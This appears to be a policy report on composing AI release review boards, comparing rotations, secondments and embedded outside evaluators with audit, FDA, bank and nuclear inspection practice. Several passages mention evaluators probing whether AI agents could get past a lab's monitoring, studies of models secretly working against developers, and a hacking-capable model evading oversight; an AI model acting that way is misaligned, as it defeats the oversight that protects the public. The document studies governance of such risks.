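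In the interview *Jennifer Mace on How Google Does SRE*, Mace, a Google reliability engineer, describes a rotation that lets developers join a reliability team for six months with their manager's permission. They can go on call, which means responding when a service fails, and do the rest of the team's work. Afterward, they return to their old team or transfer to reliability work.

According to Newson, about half of the developers stay in reliability work. The scheme is therefore a good way to recruit reliability engineers, but a manager who agrees to a rotation has a roughly even chance of losing the developer permanently. So the manager may refuse, or send someone the team can easily spare. An AI company that let managers choose whom to lend to its release board would run the same risk.

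Mace thinks returning developers help their old teams by considering reliability from the earliest stages of a design. This is plausible, but neither she nor Newson reports whether the services these developers build fail less often.

Google's reliability teams use a production readiness review to identify what a service needs to run reliably. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* calls this review the most typical first step in working with a service. An engineer writing for USENIX lists monitoring, incident handling, security and disaster recovery among the usual subjects. The engineer's team used these reviews to share its expertise with as many developers as possible, which did not require anyone to change jobs.

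According to O'Reilly's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, reliability engineers use the review to decide whether a service merits their support and to negotiate what its developers must fix first. The review is not a safety sign-off for every launch, and Mace says some Google teams have no reliability engineers. She also says reliability teams slightly prefer developers to run a new service themselves for a while first, so that the developers experience its faults.

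Mace attributes some of the reliability teams' influence to their separate chain of directors and vice-presidents. They would have less leverage if they reported to the same managers as the developers, whose main aim is to release new features. A developer on rotation joins a team with this protection, but she may lose it when she returns to her old team.

The reliability engineers can also hand a service back to its developers if the developers repeatedly break their agreement. A release board has no equivalent option, because a dangerous model remains dangerous whoever runs it. Someone on call also learns within hours whether a repair worked, whereas a board member may learn little about judging catastrophic risk in six months.

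### Sending reviewers back to operating work

INPO also sends a few of its permanent employees to work for member companies, mainly for their professional development. It does not report whether they review plants better afterwards.

The main drawback of secondments for a release board would be its members' absence. If each of eight members spent three months of every two years in an operating team, one member would be away at any given time. The company would have to give her real work, such as running evaluations or repairing a monitor, because three months of watching meetings would not restore her skills. After she returned, she would need to stay out of decisions about that work, so a team whose model is about to come up for review would be a poor choice for her posting.

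### What repeat visits do to an inspector

Fixed terms rest on the idea that reviewers become worse judges of people they know well. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested this on the FDA investigators who inspect medical device factories. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 product recalls over seven years. They estimated each plant's recall "hazard", roughly the rate at which recalls occur, adjusting for differences such as its products and recent recalls.

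Inspection results generally predicted recalls, but became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of a plant. In one version of the model, the hazard of a recall was about 27 per cent lower after a clean result than after the most serious one. Each further visit by the same investigator removed about half of that difference. Whatever the result, the hazard was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57 per cent higher after the third, than after the first.

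The FDA might have produced this pattern by sending investigators back to the plants that worried it most, but checks in the study's online appendix make this less likely. The association remained in routine inspections alone, and neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous result predicted how familiar the next investigator would be with it. Still, the FDA did not assign investigators at random. The estimate for third visits is also based on only 171 inspections, and recalls are an imperfect measure of quality, since an honest company may recall products that another would leave on sale.

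Experience at other plants made almost no difference to the hazard, so the problem was familiarity with one plant. In 73 per cent of repeat visits, the investigator had also made the previous visit, and the hazard rose with these consecutive visits. But when an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant, the hazard was about 40 per cent lower. That estimate rests on 423 visits, and the study can't show whether the colleague's visit or the investigator's time away made the difference.

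Investigators who knew a plant were no less likely to give it the most serious result. A company that monitored its reviewers by counting their objections could therefore miss this kind of decline. However, the factory auditors described earlier recorded slightly fewer violations on return visits, so the warning signs may differ between jobs.

### What happened when auditors had to rotate

Several countries require the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over to a colleague after a set time (five years for public companies in the United States). Researchers disagree about whether this helps.

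In 2014, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang reported a benefit from the compulsory rotation of audit partners in China. According to audit records, auditors corrected companies' draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before rotation and in the new partner's first year. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague was about to inspect the work, and the new partner may have looked at it afresh.

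Brian Litt and colleagues, also in 2014, found the opposite among American companies. Financial reporting was worse in the first two years under a new audit partner than in the last two under the old one, which is consistent with new partners needing time to learn a client's business. In 2021, Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz analysed data from the American audit regulator. On average, they found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

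These researchers studied different countries and measured quality in different ways, so their results may not contradict one another. The results offer little support for terms much shorter than five years. The study of FDA investigators does suggest limiting how many times in a row someone reviews the same people's work. A company could therefore keep a member on its board for several years but periodically have her lead reviews of a different team's models.

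A sensible rule might let a member lead the review of one team's models twice in a row, then make her wait until a colleague has led one. Changing the lead every time would waste knowledge, since the Microsoft code reviewers kept improving until about their fifth review of a file. The departing lead could stay on as second reviewer for the next release. She should also know from the start that her successor will re-examine her conclusions, since Lennox and colleagues' results suggest that expecting such a check may be enough to make people more careful.

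### An eight-member board

The length of a term also determines how much review experience a board's members have and how recent their operating experience is. Suppose a board has eight members, who all arrive straight from operating work and do none while they serve. The company replaces members once a year, staggers their terms and reappoints nobody. With two-year terms, it replaces four members a year. Just after the change, four members are new and four have served a year, so their mean time on the board, which is also their mean time away from operating work, is six months. This mean rises to 18 months just before the next change and averages one year over the cycle.

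The last column of the table shows the share of members' reviews that come after their fifth, when the Microsoft reviewers levelled off. The figures are based on an assumed six major reviews a year.

| Length of term | Members replaced each year | Mean time served | Did operating work in the past two years | Did operating work in the past year | In their final year | Reviews after a member's fifth |
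|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 | 6 months | 100% | 100% | 8 | 17% |
| Two years | 4 | 1 year | 100% | 50% | 4 | 58% |
| Four years | 2 | 2 years | 50% | 25% | 2 | 79% |

If operating knowledge stays useful for two years, two-year terms are better than one-year terms in almost every way, because members have twice as much experience and their knowledge is still current. If that knowledge goes out of date within a year, two-year terms still leave four members with current knowledge, which should be enough to question the raw results. The one-year board has a worse problem, because after each change no member remembers why the previous members accepted a risk or made an exception.

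One-year terms spread knowledge more widely than longer ones. Over ten years, 80 engineers would serve on the board, compared with 40 under two-year terms and 20 under four-year terms. But the company would have to train all 80 and manage without them in their usual jobs.

A board with mixed term lengths may be the best compromise. If four members served two years and four served four years, the company would replace three members a year. Members would have served 18 months on average, and six of the eight would have done operating work within the past two years. The longer-serving members would preserve institutional memory, as INPO's permanent staff do.

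OpenAI's one-year terms differ from those in the table because its leaders can reappoint members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If they reappointed a random half each year, members would stay for two years on average, and sitting members would have served about 18 months on average because a few would stay much longer. In practice, the leaders choose who stays, so a member who wants another year has a reason not to annoy them. A single two-year term would remove that yearly decision, but sitting members would then have served only one year on average.

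OpenAI's rules for the SAG don't mention secondments or a right to return to a former job. Its members are company leaders, so they may well keep running their own teams while they serve. That would keep their knowledge current, but a new term wouldn't separate them from operating work.

### OpenAI's Preparedness staff

Resident assessors go further than any secondment because they never leave the operating team. OpenAI may have moved towards this arrangement in 2026, but the facts are disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

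OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical abilities, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW treats the division of work by subject as undisputed, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

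There is a reasonable case for dividing the work, because people in a central team may have little contact with the models they assess, and other staff may treat the team as a place to file warnings. A specialist who sits beside the engineers can see a problem while it is still easy to fix. The engineers may also tell her about doubts they would leave out of a formal report.

Specialists can miss risks that span their fields. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might get past the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist might accept the hacking ability because they expect the monitors to catch any misuse, while a colleague might accept the monitors because they work well against models that can't hack. Each could approve their part of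 the safety case even though the model was unsafe.

A company with dispersed assessors therefore has a greater need for a board member who can examine how their conclusions fit together. If OpenAI's specialists work beside the engineers but Jain decides their pay and promotion, they have some of the protection that Google's reliability engineers get from having separate managers. They have much less if a product executive decides. In its statement, OpenAI said whom the research leaders report to, but not who appraises their staff.

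Frequent reorganisation can also make a company lose knowledge that a planned rotation would preserve, because staff on fixed terms know when they will leave and can brief their successors. Dylan Scandinaro had led Preparedness for about five months when he moved to work on self-improving AI. OpenAI had earlier disbanded its mission alignment team and transferred its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

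OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, so some process for restraining models survived the July changes. TNW notes that the company did not disclose who made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the specialists in their new positions had warned of a problem.

### Judging people you will soon work for

A seconded reviewer knows that she will return to her old department. If she delays one of its launches in March and goes back in June, the executive she disappointed may decide her next promotion. This can affect her judgement even if nobody threatens her.

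Shorter terms make the problem worse. If members start to worry in their final year about returning to their operating teams, all eight board members would be affected at any time under one-year terms, compared with four under two-year terms and two under four-year terms.

Internal auditors, who check their own company's finances and controls, face the same pressure. In *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) studied companies that routinely move internal auditors into operating management. They interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two board audit committee chairs, then tested their findings on company data. Companies that rotated their auditors had significantly lower-quality financial reporting. Consistent leadership of the audit team, oversight by the audit committee and direction from management could reduce the harm.

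Companies that rotate auditors may differ in other ways, so rotation may not have caused all of the difference. But the result is consistent with *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, which reports that internal auditors monitor financial reporting effectively only when they are both competent and independent. An AI company might therefore gain very little if it gave up its reviewers' independence to get current knowledge.

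The Institute of Internal Auditors has suggested safeguards for finance staff who become head of internal audit for three to five years and then go back. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013) lists five:

- The audit committee helps to choose and appraise the head of audit.
- It pays particular attention to how the head audits the department she came from and expects to rejoin.
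- She reports to someone outside that department, if possible.
- The terms of the posting discourage her from returning there.
- The posting lasts at least five years.

An AI company could adopt most of these. The board's chair and the directors' safety committee would appraise a seconded member and set her bonus while she served. Before she started, the company would promise her in writing a post at the same grade and pay after her term, preferably in a team whose models she would not review. She would take no part in decisions about her old team for the first year, or in decisions about her next team once she knew which it was.

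Five years is too long for a member valued for having recently run evaluations, but it would suit the chair better. A chair who stayed for five years and did not expect to return to an operating team could provide the steady leadership that reduced the harm in Christ and colleagues' study. OpenAI would have to change its rules, under which the role of chair should rotate.

A guaranteed post can protect a returning reviewer's salary, but managers can give her dull projects or pass her over for promotion without breaking that guarantee. Walton College's *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* raises a similar concern that the way accounting firms reassign partners may discourage them from reporting serious weaknesses in a client's controls. Directors could compare the later careers of returning reviewers with those of colleagues who never served, but with only four people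 returning each year, it would take a long time to distinguish retaliation from chance.

Managers might also retaliate less if every team lent people to the board, since each would depend on fair treatment from the others. But two teams that regularly judge each other's models could start trading favours, so the company should vary the pairings, as Turzo and Bosu recommend for code review.

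## Can outside evaluators learn enough by working inside a laboratory?

An embedded evaluator works inside the laboratory but is employed by an outside organisation. She has no company team to return to, whereas an engineer on secondment to a release review board knows that she will go back to one. Access to the laboratory's systems and staff can give the evaluator an insider's working knowledge without an insider's salary or shares. She does not vote on releases, so she can influence them only if her findings reach the people who decide.

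Most outside evaluators have worked at a greater distance. For its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran the model through OpenAI's programming interface, read its unedited reasoning, and tried a version without the usual guardrails. It also received written answers to a questionnaire. An evaluator with this access can learn a lot about a model but has to rely mostly on what the company says about how staff use and monitor it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's public account before publication.

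METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, got closer when they investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the investigators noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the company's AI agents had done, and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If OpenAI had allowed only one short visit, they would probably have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

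### Three arrangements in 2026

OpenAI tried a longer stay that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA reports that they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

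A METR employee had also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week exercise, which METR's *Updates* lists under March. These results are good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find faults the company's staff have missed. It is unclear how much the access helped, because nobody gave a similar team the same task without it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more ambitious arrangement, in which six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Clubic reports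 that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
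- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- In the third, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it wider rights afterwards. This order makes sense for protecting secrets, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable during its first review, when it most needs to show its independence.

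On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reproduces many of the terms. Each organisation has its own question and receives the access OpenAI thinks that question needs. In the table, "not reported" means the announcements and press accounts considered here don't give the detail.

| Evaluator and host | People | Duration | Access | Publication | Question |
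|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One from each | Three weeks | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Could agents get past the monitoring? |
| METR at Anthropic | Six | No end date reported | Close to that of internal risk staff | No approval needed; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | How large are the risks, and how well does Anthropic manage them? |
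| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? |
| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | Did the model misbehave in ways that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed? |
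| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests, safety case documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Are the alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | The internal workings of models | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | What is happening inside a model during training? |

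If Apollo's six people all work full time, they will put in two person-years, compared with about six person-weeks for the summer pilot. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main readers are the researchers whose models it is studying.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't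 be enough* (2026).

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to staff who weren't on the list. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, it said evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and monitoring systems.

The critics are right that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Evaluators need permission to talk to staff, while employees do not, and a six-week project is not continuing access. OpenAI could still keep the promise later, since it calls these agreements a first phase.

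Whether the limits matter depends on the question. Apollo may be able to use training data and experiments to judge whether training rewarded subversion, without reading anyone's messages. But an evaluator who wanted to know whether staff had rushed a test to meet a launch date would need to read staff messages or talk frankly with the people involved. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A release review board depends on the company following them, and an insider would be far better placed than an outsider to find out whether it does.

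Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule protects readers from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decide how much of a worried employee's account becomes public when no document supports it.

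### The dismissed employees

Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and others wrote to the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal until the previous week.

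They asked OpenAI to embed outside safety auditors as it had promised, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to state clearly how employees could work with outside organisations. They also denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates.

OpenAI gave a different explanation on 9 October. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. The company also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement.

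OpenAI did not publish the evidence for these findings. Korbak said managers told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said they told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Both sides have an interest in their own version, and outsiders can't tell which is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person's job is to help evaluators.

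Whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly to evaluators. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a list of what employees may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first, and it could do so without discussing the three cases.

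### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangers to the public early. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

An American bank can't choose its examiners, send them away or edit their findings, and regulators can penalise it for unsafe practices. Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. But METR can tell the public what it thinks, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential by law.

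Some bank examiners deferred to the banks they supervised, despite having legal power over them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to the banks, feared contradicting their own superiors, and sought consensus so persistently that they weakened their findings. One employee said that "capture", in which supervisors adopt the outlook of the people they supervise, had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some turned out to be disruptive.

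The New York Fed then put more specialists into its bank teams. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and was fired after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. In the following years, American regulators moved some examiners out of the banks and into their own offices, partly to protect the examiners' independence.

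Beim's account came from interviews, so it can't show how much deference contributed to the crisis. Examiners based at the regulator may also have missed the danger, as many economists did. But an examiner who eats lunch with her colleagues at the regulator has more chances to test her views on people outside the bank. METR's six staff may have fewer such chances, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the team with fewer people who could tell them if their standards slipped.

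The evidence on whether AI evaluators defer to laboratories is mixed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later, so this public criticism did not end the relationship.

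METR and Redwood acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone (METR, 2026). They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their motive was reasonable, since a company that regrets its first investigation may refuse a second. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider that risk.

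### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, bases inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Altman promised something similar in September, but nuclear operators are legally required to provide it.

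The NRC normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site, to stop them becoming too close to the people they inspect. The FDA investigators described earlier became less reliable after only two or three visits to a factory, but a resident inspector works at the plant every day and needs time to learn a complicated installation, which may justify a longer limit. Neither case gives an exact limit for AI evaluators. Anthropic and METR could agree on one now, before anyone has grown comfortable, and stagger the six departures so that some of the team always know the systems.

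Having inspectors on site did not prevent the corrosion of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. GAO found that the resident inspectors knew of warning signs, such as deposits of boric acid on the lid and filters clogged with it. They had all the access they needed but lacked the particular knowledge to realise how serious these signs were.

### What a team needs to know and see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors have expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. An organisation that lacks some of this expertise could work with others or hire specialists. The access companies give auditors would include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff.

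Auditors would examine the company as a whole, because a sound test of one model can miss a danger that arises from how staff use it. They would also choose their own measures and criteria rather than only check the company's. OpenAI's agreement with METR partly meets this standard. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but that run is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

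Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They describe the first as the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI. They recommend the second, in which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The fourth would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company. They conclude that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

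By that standard, METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks like a move towards the second level. Even employee-level access would not reveal a determined deception, because a company can also deceive its own employees. A board should therefore treat an embedded team's approval as evidence about what the team could examine, and ask which things the team was unable to examine.

Six of the paper's authors worked at METR, Apollo or Transluce, so people from organisations that want more access helped write the recommendations to expand it. This is a reason to check their arguments, but people who had tried to assess AI companies were also the most likely to know which documents they had needed.

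### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues that outside evaluators cannot learn enough this way. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that a team with the same access as employees would also face the same volume of documents, and would spend most of its capacity keeping up. Large banks, he noted, have bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of established process.

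The team can work from a sample of the records. Suppose a company has 200 safety decisions on record and broke its own rules in 10 of them. If evaluators read 40 at random and recognise any violation they see, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the company broke its rules in only one decision, their chance falls to 20 per cent. Six people can therefore usefully look for habits, such as regularly skipping a test, but may easily miss a single disastrous violation.

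For these odds to hold, the evaluators must pick the 40 files themselves. If managers choose the files or know in advance which ones the team will read, the sample may contain fewer problems than the rest. A team that can browse internal systems freely has a large advantage here over one that has to request documents.

A small team could also concentrate on the decisions that matter most. An embedded evaluator who follows one model from training to release will see little of the company's other work, but she will know whether the evidence given to the board matches what happened.

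### Who chooses the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. A laboratory disappointed with an evaluator can invite someone else next time without ever making a threat.

METR does not accept payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should make it less dependent on any one laboratory's goodwill. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt its independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could make evaluators too trusting of Anthropic, but people who worry about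 catastrophic risk also have a strong reason to look for it.

Other evaluators have more direct financial ties. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the first phase of work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, although it thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an evaluator. Goodfire reportedly declined, but any company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

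Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that all companies use standard terms, so that no company can shop for a lenient auditor. More than 200 researchers asked in a public letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. An AI company could also choose its evaluators from a scientific academy's list, as with a board's advisers.

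### The same people on both sides

Few people have the necessary skills, so they tend to move between evaluators and the companies those evaluators assess. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, and Apollo is now assessing OpenAI. Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

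These moves bring recent experience into evaluation, but an evaluator may go easy on a company that could soon employ her, just as a seconded reviewer may go easy on her future manager. They may also lead an outside team to make many of the same mistakes as the company's own staff.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and evaluation teams. If an evaluator had to wait a year before joining a company she had evaluated, the first temptation would be weaker, but she might lose her best chance of a job. Making a former employee wait a year before evaluating her old company would reduce her bias, but her knowledge would go out of date. It would make more sense to let her join the evaluation team at once, keep her away from work she or her close colleagues did, and publish her connection to the company.

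Using the same evaluators at several laboratories also has an advantage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Someone who has seen several companies' safeguards may notice that one company's are unusually weak, which a permanent employee of that company might never learn. Laboratories are considering banning evaluators from working inside two of them at once, to protect trade secrets. Such a ban could remove some of this benefit unless evaluators can still share general lessons with colleagues.

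Mixing professions would do more to reduce shared blind spots. A team of METR researchers could include a former bank examiner or accident investigator, who would know less about AI but would have seen how other organisations hide problems from themselves.

### Getting the findings to the board

An evaluator's report can improve a release decision only if the board sees it in time. METR and Redwood finished their pilot on 11 August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Monitoring was among the main questions about the model's safety. The public summary appeared on 22 October. OpenAI also received a 61-page internal report, but the published accounts do not show when, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the directors read it.

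OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards or provide more evidence for them. If the team that makes the claims also summarises the assessment for the board, it can leave out findings that don't fit its claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full, unredacted report to the company's board and executives, even if the public receives a shorter version. To make sure that directors pay attention, bank examiners include a page in the standard examination report for them to sign after they have read it.

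An AI company could send the evaluators' report to the release review board and the directors' committee at the same time, before the decision. The evaluators would attend the meeting to answer questions. They should not vote, because they would later have to assess the results of a decision they had helped make. The board would record which findings it accepted and why it rejected the rest.

Rules on publication shouldn't limit what evaluators can tell the board. If an employee tells Apollo about a skipped test and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may be unable to publish the claim, but it can still tell the board, which can ask for the test records. Evaluators should be able to withhold the employee's name, particularly from a board made up of company leaders.

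Each report also needs a date and a statement of what would make it obsolete. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and the company was expanding the system while they worked. A board relying on their conclusions in September would have needed to know what had changed and whether anyone independent had checked the fixes.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it does not link them to the six embedded staff in its list of updates. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would receive information on how test results inform decisions to release a model, a subject that none of OpenAI's other announced assessments covers.

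## How can a laboratory test whether its board is well composed?

A release review board with a clean record may have been lucky. Suppose a board has approved 20 releases and none has led to a known failure. If each approval had a chance *f* of leading to failure, the probability of 20 clean approvals would be (1 − *f*)²⁰. This probability falls to 5 per cent when *f* is 13.9 per cent, so the record can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of about one in seven. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers the harm in question: after *n* patients, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). To bring this bound below 1 per cent, a board would need 299 clean approvals, which would take about 50 years at six major releases a year.

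Even this calculation understates how often the board could be wrong, because it assumes that every failure comes to light. A criminal may use a model's help years after the release, and investigators may never connect the crime to the model. If only half of all failures become known, the upper bound doubles to 28 per cent. If only one in ten becomes known, a board that was wrong every time would still have a 12 per cent chance of a clean record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. An AI company can ask the same questions about its releases.

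A company can learn more by testing the board directly. It can give the same file to two panels, plant flaws in a file, score members' forecasts, or have the board review old releases with the outcomes hidden.

### Two panels, one file

In the duplicate test, two panels review the same file without communicating, and the company compares their findings and verdicts. Machine learning researchers have run this test twice at the NeurIPS conference, where committees of volunteers decide which papers to accept.

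In 2014, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent about 10 per cent of submissions to two committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment in 2021, in which the committees did not know they were being tested and disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent.

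Most of the agreement came from papers that neither committee accepted. When one committee accepted a paper in 2021, the other rejected it about half the time. High overall agreement could also mislead a release board, because two panels that each approved 90 per cent of releases at random would agree on 82 per cent of them.

The NeurIPS reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is closer to what a release board does. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

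After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had disagreed. The reviewers called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of responses, stood by the original decision in 45 per cent, and preferred the other committee's decision in only 7 per cent. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. These disagreements would be the most useful to an AI company, because it could check which side was right and ask which member had noticed the fault.

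Agreement alone can't show that a panel is right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references.

To learn about composition, the company also needs a baseline. NeurIPS drew both committees from the same pool, so their disagreements show how much depends on chance. A company would have to compare pairs of panels with the same mix of members against pairs with different mixes. If same-mix pairs disagreed on 20 per cent of files and different-mix pairs on 40 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 160 files, 80 for each kind of pair. A company with six major releases a year would need more than 25 years to collect that many.

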